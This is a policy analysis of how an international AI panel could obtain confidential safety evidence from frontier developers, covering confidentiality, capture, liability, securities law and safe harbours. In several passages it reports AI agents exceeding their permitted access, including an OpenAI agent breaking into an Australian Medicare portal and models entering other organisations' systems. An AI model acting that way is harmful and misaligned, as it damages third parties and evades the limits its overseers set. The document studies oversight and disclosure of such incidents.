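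OpenAI said that evaluators test its models before release under a non-disclosure agreement, so they need its approval to publish. It also makes the final decision on which of their findings appear in its own safety documentation. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and does not name them, whereas the evaluator METR is funded by donations and does not accept money from AI companies. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said that they do not log or keep evaluators' inputs and outputs, which keeps the evaluators' test questions secret from the companies.

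### What made sharing acceptable

None of the companies has said which term persuaded it, but the arrangements share several features. Very few people see the evidence. One person worked inside Anthropic and three inside OpenAI, and METR's internal rules also limit access in its remote work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers on a given evaluation can see a confidential model's outputs, and that everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR checks the backgrounds of new staff and puts them through mock questioning. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and warns staff that even denying access to a model can reveal information. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

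The questions are also narrow. OpenAI let evaluators read its agents' reasoning at length, but for less than three weeks and with seven questions to answer. In other cases it has asked outsiders only to review its methods. OpenAI says this suited its large worst-case experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to run them. Reviewing methods and evidence is also much closer to what a panel could do than running tests.

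Both METR deals let companies check the report for secrets before publication and left METR to write the conclusions, but the companies kept different amounts of control. The four companies that shared one report, in which METR avoided comparing them, gave up the right to approve the text. OpenAI, which was the only company in its report and had just had a serious incident, kept a broad right to redact. A company may be more willing to give up control of the text when other companies are in the same report, although with two cases this is only a guess.

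Contracts combine these features, and companies share much less without one. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in September that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested after several cybersecurity incidents, and had not fully answered most of his questions. He had requested their release without an agreement on who would read the logs or what they could quote. The comparison with OpenAI's thousand transcripts is loose because the companies and incidents differ, but a panel's request would currently resemble Casar's more than METR's.

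### The same terms with a panel from 37 countries

The small, vetted team would be the hardest feature to reproduce. All 40 members of the UN panel can see every working group's drafts, and companies have no say in who is appointed. A multinational membership need not prevent sharing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear facilities in many countries, but the inspected state must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. The UN panel could show a company's evidence to only two or three members, but the others would then have to endorse conclusions without having seen the evidence behind them.

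Companies would get to review the panel's text only as a courtesy. The co-chairs could promise to show a company every sentence about it before publication, and they would have good reason to keep that promise, because a panel that broke it would get no more evidence. But the promise would not bind the other members, and it would protect only the published text. Up to 40 people might have read the original evidence before then. Because members serve in a personal capacity, a company could ask each of them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but members who signed could not discuss the evidence with colleagues who had not.

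Without a contract, leaving silently would also protect a company less. The company could stop cooperating with a panel at any time, but it could not make members return or delete evidence they had already received. Embedded assessments reduce this problem by keeping the evidence on company devices. A panel could do something similar by sending a few members to read documents in the company's offices, if the company's government allowed it.

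An international panel could easily adopt the practice of asking narrow questions. For a thematic brief, for example, it could ask developers how many times in a year an agent had left its permitted environment. The panel would not need model access, and the answer would reveal few trade secrets, but the company would have to trust the panel not to use it for something else later.

Editorial independence is the feature that would carry over best, since the UN does not approve the panel's findings and the panel does not depend on free model access from the companies it writes about. The panel could therefore be blunter than METR. But companies would find independence the least attractive of these features if it came without the others. The panel also has less to offer them in return, because it will not find a fault in a company's monitoring system in time for engineers to fix it the next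 day.

The panel could instead have its questions asked under other organizations' contracts with developers. METR tentatively planned a second round of its assessment for late 2026. Before that round or a later one, the panel could suggest questions for the questionnaire, and the companies would answer METR on terms they have already accepted. The panel could use whatever the companies approved for publication, and METR would indicate in its redaction statement whether the omissions mattered. The panel would have to trust METR on that, and it would learn nothing about developers that did not participate.

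## Influence over findings and rules as a reason to take part

Developers care what an international panel concludes because governments may base rules on it. The UN panel cannot recommend policy, but a definition or measure in its report can still end up in a regulation. A developer that supplies evidence can affect both the findings and the rules, which may be a stronger reason to take part than a general reputation for candour. This influence also gives readers a reason to distrust what the panel writes afterwards, because it can bend an assessment or rule towards the interests of the industry concerned. This is called capture, and it can happen without anyone lying.

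### How evidence becomes influence

The simplest way to influence a panel is to choose which data it sees. Suppose a developer tests in ten settings how often its agents try to leave their permitted environment, and finds rates of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 9%. The average is 4.5%. If the company passes on only the five lowest results, the panel sees an average of 2%, even though every figure it has is true. A list of all the tests would reveal that results were missing, especially if the company had to file it before running them. The panel could also pick at random which results to see.

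Companies can also influence how a panel measures a problem. If a developer has ten times as many agent runs as last year and five times as many breaches, its breaches per run have halved. The company would rather report that rate than the total number of breaches, which a government worried about total harm would want to know. The company gains more if regulators adopt its preferred measure, because it already collects the data and rivals may not. A panel can limit this influence by choosing its measures before it sees any results and asking for the raw counts.

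But a framing that suits developers does not prove that they influenced it. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI obscures the people who build the systems more than the OECD and EU definitions it draws on do. Salvaggio attributes this to an apparent wish to be neutral, and notes that elsewhere in the same report the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

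A company that reviews a draft learns the conclusions early and can prepare its response and press for softer wording. In return, the panel gets corrections from people who know the systems. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' answers once a report is finished, which makes it embarrassing to request a change without giving evidence. An AI panel would have to redact some comments, but it could still disclose which companies requested substantive changes and whether the panel made them.

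Lending staff to a panel gives a company a say in what the panel studies and early knowledge of what it will ask next. The panel can bar these experts from drafting passages about their employer, but they may still consider how their work will affect their careers. Funding a panel is a cruder way to gain influence, which the panel can limit by publishing the amounts and conditions and pooling the money.

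The threat of losing access is the hardest pressure to detect because nobody has to state it. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its report. A panel could rely less on any one company by seeking a second source for each important claim, and it could agree in writing with each company on how long access lasts and what may end it. It could also announce when a company withdraws, but the four companies in METR's pilot were free to leave without an announcement and might not have joined otherwise.

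### Company staff and donors at the UN panel

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Two more members work at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops its own models, and Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. The panel can have at most two members per affiliation, which stops any single company from dominating but does not limit the industry as a whole.

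Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments argued over how independent the panel should be from governments but widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. Oweke doubts that this protection will work, partly because some of the four members' employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy.

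The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face incident is some evidence that companies have not captured the panel. OpenAI had supplied some of the evidence, yet the UN criticised both the lax security and current training methods in its press release. However, the panel's company-affiliated members work for OpenAI's competitors and partners, and a competitor's employee has little reason to soften criticism of OpenAI. A brief about an incident at Google DeepMind or Meta would be a better test.

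The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay. Its secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without them. No frontier AI developer is on the list, but the UN General Assembly's rules would allow one to donate if the UN made the contribution public. A panel with so few donors would find it hard to refuse such an offer.

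Companies can also gain access to the UN without supplying evidence. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that the UN and its telecommunications agency were setting up a separate AI for Good Global Commission. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs it, and Amazon's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder are among its members. If a seat on a commission already gives companies some influence, they have less reason to share confidential evidence with a panel to gain influence.

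### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The General Assembly requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and to keep doing so if appointed. An earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, although it explicitly covered "potential and perceived" conflicts and the final text does not. Neither version excludes people who work for AI companies. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), which covers the panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, bars members from being employees or contractors of any AI provider in a way that could affect their independence. That rule would probably disqualify all six of the UN members named above.

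Criticism of the UN panel began within days of its preliminary report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had named its donors without giving the amounts or conditions and had published no declarations by individual members. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture. They compared the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They wanted the UN panel to follow the Agency's more open model.

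Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel warns about developers assessing their own products, yet its claims about capabilities rely heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. The complaint is fair, though the panel has few alternatives. It could label each figure with who produced it, who paid for it and whether anyone outside the company had checked it. Tucker and colleagues had their own connections to declare, as Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

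According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest when Byline Times investigated the panel's ties to donors in September. Such ties are less direct than a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a donor with money in a company may care what a panel writes about it. The United Nations' *FAQ* addresses doubts about independence in general by citing the disclosure rule and stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

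*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures where necessary, including recusal, where a member steps aside from a decision. A procedure can work and still find conflicts, and it would be odd if a check of 40 prominent AI experts had found none. But readers cannot tell which members recused themselves from which decisions. The panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of recusals for each report, without revealing members' private finances.

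Panel members who don't work for developers might also have interests that affect the findings. According to the United Nations, Ukraine objected to the Russian member's ties to a state-owned bank. Tucker and colleagues noted that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not question anyone's integrity, but wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics.

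### Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report

Companies that review drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* can argue for different wording, but the independent writers decide the content. Chinese developers don't have that chance, so the report is more likely to reflect how the large American companies see a problem. Governments choose their own nominees as expert advisers to the report, so they can also bring in people from companies. A UK government list of the advisers names Hiroaki Kitano, a Sony executive, for Japan.

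The British government pays most of the costs. In April 2025 it announced that Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, would receive a £720,000 contract without competition to employ researchers and writers for the report. Kahl accepts the practical reason, that the staff had to answer to Bengio as chair, but notes that the government would not publish its conflict-of-interest assessment. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio also founded, has won a grant of up to £697,756 from a British research programme funded partly by industry. Bengio sits on that programme's advisory board, which the government says has no role in choosing grants. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing and asks only whether anyone checks how such roles interact.

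### Ozone and tobacco

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a good example of industry experts making a panel more useful. The treaty first required a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Its technology panel and specialist committees recruited engineers from companies that used these chemicals in refrigeration, electronics and fire protection. In 1989 the panel judged that a cut of at least 95% by 2000 was technically feasible. Governments agreed the next year to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date to 1996.

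Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) attributes much of the speed to these technical assessments. The engineers knew things that government scientists could not easily have found out. Electronics makers, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning. Much of the halon in fire extinguishers escaped during tests and training, so users could cut emissions sharply without changing how they fought fires.

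The companies had good reasons to be honest. The treaty had already set a schedule for phasing out the chemicals, so companies that used them had to find replacements and could learn from the other engineers on the committee. Chemical producers could sell the substitutes. If a company exaggerated the difficulty of switching, a competitor on the committee might contradict it. The committees also assessed only whether a replacement would work and by when, while governments decided what to ban.

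Formal rules were probably less important at first. The panel's members now serve in a personal capacity, publish declarations of interest and step aside when they have a conflict, but governments added many of these rules after the period of fastest progress. The method also worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The committee responsible for it had much more trouble agreeing because many growers saw no good substitute and expected to lose money.

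Tobacco companies had no such reason to help the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2000, an expert committee chaired by Thomas Zeltner reported to WHO on company documents that had become public through American lawsuits. It found that the companies had worked for years to undermine WHO's efforts on tobacco, and had in some cases paid consultants while they held positions at WHO.

*The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations* (McDaniel, Solomon and Malone, 2005) uses similar documents to study three disputes over tobacco pesticides. In two of them, the industry changed the outcome by hiring former agency scientists, who wrote reports for the US Environmental Protection Agency and WHO that favoured its position. These scientists were valuable to the companies because they were qualified and knew how the agencies worked.

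Companies that used CFCs could switch to another chemical and keep making refrigerators, but tobacco companies could not sell a safe cigarette. Accurate findings about harm could only reduce their sales, so they gained from doubt and delay. The payments were also secret, and recusal rules cannot deal with interests that nobody knows about. WHO has since tightened its rules on experts' interests and refuses to work with the tobacco industry.

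Frontier AI developers resemble the ozone engineers on some questions and the tobacco companies on others. If a panel asks how to detect an agent that has left its permitted environment, most developers want the answer and would gain from hearing how others do it. If it asks whether a company released a model too early, an honest answer may cost that company money. No treaty obliges developers to solve either problem by a deadline, so even on the first question they have less reason to cooperate than the CFC users had.

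### Influence as a price for evidence

Supporters of a role for industry argue that a panel would know too little without industry's input. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels use private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and may share more of it if a panel consults them regularly. It is also fair to let a company answer a claim about itself before governments read it. A company that hands over sensitive evidence takes a risk, so it may reasonably expect the panel at least to hear its interpretation.

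Opponents reply that a panel is only useful if people believe it is independent. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made this case about the EU's panel in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It argued that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the European Commission could not hope to manage conflicts of interest and should avoid even the appearance of one. It also warned that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. The UN panel makes no decisions that a court could overturn, but its reports can still lose their authority. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

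The opponents are right that companies should not control a panel's conclusions, but their argument is weaker against letting companies comment. If a developer says that a panel has misread a test, others can check that claim against the data, but they cannot check how the developer chose which data to share or whether a panel member removed a sentence for fear of losing access. A panel can therefore hear companies' objections and answer them in writing, while refusing them any say over what it concludes or which of their competitors it studies.

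Morse and colleagues proposed a structure close to this before the UN chose its own. Experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft the main report. A separate council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft. It could also add footnotes to the report, but only by unanimous agreement, which would make it hard for one company to insert a complaint about its own treatment. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three people with industry ties, so technical knowledge would still reach the drafting early.

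The plan is less strict about governments, which could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. A company that failed to persuade the experts could lobby its government instead. The UN panel is better protected against this because no government or UN body approves its text.

Tucker and colleagues would add a standing committee on conflicts, rules on recusal, and published declarations for every member. They also want pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report, and a published account of how the panel weighs evidence and handles disagreement. These measures would do little to deter a developer that wants to correct errors, but they would deter one that hoped to shape the findings quietly, and the panel might lose that company's evidence.

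The UN panel could adopt most of these safeguards without starting again. A ban on company employees would be hard to introduce before the current members' terms end in early 2029, but the panel could already stop those employees from drafting passages about their employers or their employers' direct competitors. It could also set up an industry council under its existing power to consult outside experts. The General Assembly can revisit the panel's terms in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel, and could then add the separation between evidence suppliers and drafters to the rules.

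## Liability and the risk that shared evidence is used in court

A developer that shares evidence to influence a panel's findings must also consider that someone suing it could obtain that evidence. Suppose a developer tells a panel that its agents got around network restrictions in 3 of 200 tests. A year later, one of those agents breaks into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. The hospital could use the developer's letter to the panel as evidence that the developer had known of the danger for a year before the break-in.

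Under American law, a company can owe much more for an accident if it knew about the danger beforehand. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded people's safety. The plaintiffs in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) used Ford's own crash tests to show that it knew the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

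### How a plaintiff could get the evidence

During discovery, a stage before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A hospital suing a developer could ask for everything the developer had sent to an international panel. The UN's archives may be immune from such demands, but the developer's copies are not.

Sharing most technical evidence with a panel adds less legal risk than it might seem. Engineers' test results and incident logs are ordinary business records, and plaintiffs can demand them whether or not a panel has seen them. Sharing mainly makes the important records easier to find, because the company has already picked them out and may have written a covering letter explaining why they are worrying.

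Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Lawyers often direct the internal investigation after a serious incident, so the clearest account of what went wrong may be privileged. A company that voluntarily gives this account to an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege, and plaintiffs can then demand the account too.

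Companies have asked courts to accept selective waiver, which would let them show a privileged document to a government agency and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the idea in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) its lawyers' report on possible bribery, and the court worried that companies would stop commissioning such investigations if they lost the privilege by cooperating.

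Almost every other federal appeals court to consider the question has disagreed. Westinghouse gave the SEC and the Justice Department the results of an internal investigation into alleged bribes for a nuclear plant contract. In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), the Third Circuit held that the company had waived its right to withhold those results from the Philippine government, which was suing it, even though the Justice Department had promised confidentiality. Qwest, a telecoms company, lost the same argument in 2006 over 220,000 pages. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), as a California state appeals court had in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004). These courts reason that privilege exists to let clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and that a client who shows a privileged document to others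 no longer needs that protection.

Giving a privileged document to an international panel could expose more of a developer's other documents than giving it to a US federal agency. When Congress enacted Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2008, it left out a proposed clause that would have let companies share privileged documents with federal agencies without waiving the privilege against private plaintiffs. The rule does limit how far a waiver extends to other documents on the same subject, but only if the disclosure was made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. A developer that gave a UN panel one privileged memo might therefore have to give plaintiffs related memos as well.

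Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company generally waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or making it much easier for an adversary to get. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the DC Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not waived it by sharing material with its auditor, which had a duty of confidentiality. A developer could make the same argument about panel members who had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the comparison is imperfect because a panel exists to publish what it learns.

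A hypothetical calculation shows how privilege affects the expected cost of sharing a document. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit in which one document would add $500 million to the damages. If the document is an ordinary test record, plaintiffs might have an 80% chance of getting it if the company hasn't shared it and a 90% chance if it has. Sharing then adds 5% × 10% × $500 million, or $2.5 million, to the expected cost. If the document is a privileged memo that plaintiffs could not otherwise get, sharing raises their chance from zero to 90% and adds 5% × 90% × $500 million, or $22.5 million. A panel that asks for test records but not lawyers' analyses avoids most of this cost.

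### What plaintiffs and regulators are already using

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California unfair competition law, documented cyberattacks by AI systems, and the companies' own warnings. The warnings they quote include Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

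Both men were speaking in public about AI in general. A confidential letter about one model's test results would be much more specific, and courts usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. Still, the nonprofits could bring this case without any confidential evidence, so a developer can be sued even if it refuses to help a panel. If the case reaches discovery, the nonprofits can also demand internal records that no panel has seen.

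Florida's suit against OpenAI is about harm to ChatGPT users, but it also depends on what the company knew. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of pursuing growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida has asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A company facing such a request might benefit from having shared evidence, because telling the judge that independent experts had already examined its tests would help to show reasonable care.

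The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is collecting the same kind of material. On 14 October, it demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with their marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC can use these to check whether a company's own records contradict what it told customers. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that companies' voluntary safety statements could become evidence in this way.

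*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating METR. The investigation began before OpenAI's rogue-agent incident, so the company's disclosure of that incident did not cause it. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious source of evidence for investigators, as is a panel member who lives in the United States. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance on how to handle legally compelled disclosure. A contract could require the recipient of the evidence to warn the company about a subpoena so that the company could object in court, but the contract could not cancel the subpoena.

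### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's experience in Australia shows how the record of an incident can hurt a company that reports it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for public tip-offs. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

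Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Much of the anger was about the delay, which OpenAI's own record makes easier to criticise. The company told Australia 83 days after the breach, and its August record shows that it knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email. Without that record, OpenAI could have blamed the whole delay on the difficulty of finding one bad run among billions.

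If OpenAI had told an international panel about the breach in August, Australia would also have had reason to complain that foreign scientists heard before the victim. A developer should therefore notify anyone harmed by an incident before it sends a panel the details. A government that receives a report may also be unable to keep it private. In November, after a senator asked for them, a minister tabled in the Australian parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach.

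But OpenAI would probably not have been better off saying nothing. Australian agencies had failed to detect the breach, so it might have stayed secret for a while, but if it had leaked later, OpenAI's silence would have looked like concealment. The company also gave the agency details of the vulnerability, which allowed the agency to close the portal and move the data.

### Securities law for listed developers

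Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, and Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were listed already. Such companies may worry that telling a panel something important before telling investors would break the law. The main rule is the SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). If a company gives material non-public information to certain people, it must also publish that information, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not.

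The regulation mainly covers disclosure to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. A scientist on a panel is usually none of these. The regulation exempts anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so a signed agreement would remove the problem even for a panel member who owned shares.

Insider-trading law then applies to the recipients. Under *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a person who trades on information in breach of a duty to its source commits fraud. A promise of confidentiality may not be enough to create that duty. In 2009 a judge dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban because the SEC alleged that he had agreed to keep a company's plans confidential, but not that he had agreed to refrain from trading. An appeals court revived the case without settling the question, and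 a jury later cleared Cuban. A panel's agreement should therefore explicitly ban trading on the information and tipping off others.

Courts treat a safety finding as material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, they weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Anthropic has said the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Evidence that made such an outcome much more likely could well be material.

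A larger risk is that a company tells a panel one thing and investors another. In 2018 Google staff found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Shareholders could similarly use a developer's letter to a panel as evidence that the company knew of a risk it had not disclosed to them. A newly listed company faces a stricter standard, because investors can sue it over a material misstatement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to mislead them.

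### Three American safe harbours

Congress or a regulator could reduce these risks with a safe harbour. Courts are unlikely to create one. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to shield a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to carry them out. The table compares three existing safe harbours in other industries.

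| Programme | What it protects | What it leaves out | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected critical infrastructure information (law of 2002) | Security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. Public records laws do not reach it, and nobody may use it directly in a civil suit without the company's consent | Information submitted in regulatory proceedings, and anything others obtain independently. Criminal investigators may use protected material | About 290 submissions by January 2006, two years after the programme opened |
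| Patient safety work product (law of 2005) | Reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, a listed body that studies errors. They are privileged in most civil, criminal and administrative proceedings | Medical records, billing records and anything the hospital keeps separately for other purposes | 59% of hospitals in a 2019 federal study worked with such an organisation |
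| Aviation Safety Reporting System (since 1976) | The identity of pilots and others who report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report within ten days | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | From about 400 reports a month in the early years to more than 8,000 by the late 2010s |

The infrastructure programme offers companies strong protection in court, but it attracted few submissions at first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2006 that companies were unsure what information the government needed, how officials would use it, and who would see it. Companies would have the same doubts about an AI panel that obtained legal protection before deciding what to ask for.

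Under the hospital law, disclosing work product generally does not waive its privilege. In the 2019 study by the health department's inspector general, 80% of participating hospitals said feedback from their patient safety organisation had helped prevent further harm. The limits of the privilege are still disputed. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

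In aviation, pilots' willingness to report depended on who received the reports as well as on legal protection. The FAA first collected them in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the next year and removes names before it shares anything. The growth in reports cannot be attributed to immunity alone, since air traffic also grew and filing became easier.

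The system also protects people more than companies. Airlines run a related scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to their employer and the FAA. Courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain these reports. A Florida federal court recognised a qualified privilege for the reports in 1997, but a Kentucky court refused to do so in 2008 in litigation over a crash that killed 49 people. A developer would want a clearer answer before relying on a similar scheme.

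### Whether protection hides wrongdoing

Critics of safe harbours object that a company can confess to a friendly body and escape the consequences. Something close to this happened at Southwest Airlines in 2007. Under an FAA programme that spares airlines civil penalties if they report and immediately correct a violation, Southwest disclosed that it had missed required fuselage inspections on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for about a week, with the consent of an FAA supervisor. Two FAA inspectors told Congress about this the next year, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

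Defenders of safe harbours reply that a well-written one protects the report but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. The Supreme Court made the same distinction for attorney-client privilege in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A patient who sues a hospital still gets the medical record, though not the hospital's later analysis of the error. Under such a safe harbour, an AI developer would still have to hand over its logs, but not the summary it wrote for a panel.

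This reply is weaker for AI than for medicine. An injured patient knows they were harmed and roughly when, whereas Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, did not know anything had happened. A plaintiff who received the logs of billions of runs could easily miss the one that mattered. A safe harbour for AI evidence should therefore apply only if the company has already told the people affected, and it should not cover crimes or deliberate concealment.

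The law gives companies some reason to investigate, though they might still decide that it is safest not to. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. A developer that never tested its agents for break-ins could still lose in court because it should have known about them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that finding a worrying practice early lets a company fix it before it leads to an incident or enforcement action.

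A developer may still owe less in damages if it does not know about a danger. A plaintiff can recover compensation by proving that the company should have known, but punitive damages usually require proof that it did know. Developers can also go a long time without finding out. According to Brinsa, Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after a competitor's disclosure, and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first about three months earlier. A safe harbour would be most useful for searches like this one, which a cautious lawyer might otherwise advise against.

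No existing American scheme covers evidence that an AI developer gives to an international panel. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, exempts incident reports to the state from public records requests but does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's copy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators, which would protect the people who test a model but not the company that supplies evidence about it.

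A 2006 banking law may be the best model for Congress. It lets a bank give privileged documents to its supervisors, including foreign banking authorities, without waiving the privilege against anyone else. A similar law could cover named international panels and also keep a company's correspondence with them out of civil suits. Such a law would bind only American courts, so a developer would still have to consider how an Australian prosecutor could use that correspondence.

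## What competitors could learn from safety evidence

A competitor could use a developer's evidence the day it received it, while a plaintiff might need years in court to gain anything from it. Safety evidence often shows how a company builds its models or what it will release next. A competitor would gain much more from some kinds of evidence than from others.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

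Raw model reasoning can help a rival train a copy through distillation, in which a weaker model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models. For example, Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* by Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. A rival can do the same without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. The reasoning is especially useful because it shows how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude therefore now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. A panel that asked for complete reasoning records would be requesting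 material that developers try to keep from their own customers.

The panel would need far fewer records than a distiller collects. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba gathered over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. METR's evaluators read little more than a thousand transcripts during their whole investigation at OpenAI. An agent's transcript can be much longer than a single exchange, but the difference in volume is still very large.

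However, a small, well-chosen set of examples can be valuable. In 2025 a team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford trained an open-weight model on just 1,000 questions, picked for difficulty and variety, with reasoning from a Google model. The result beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. A panel would instead pick transcripts that show misbehaviour, which are mostly poor training material, but records of skilled hacking are an exception. Anthropic reports that Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, specifically sought American models' solutions to hacking problems before it released its GLM 5.3 model.

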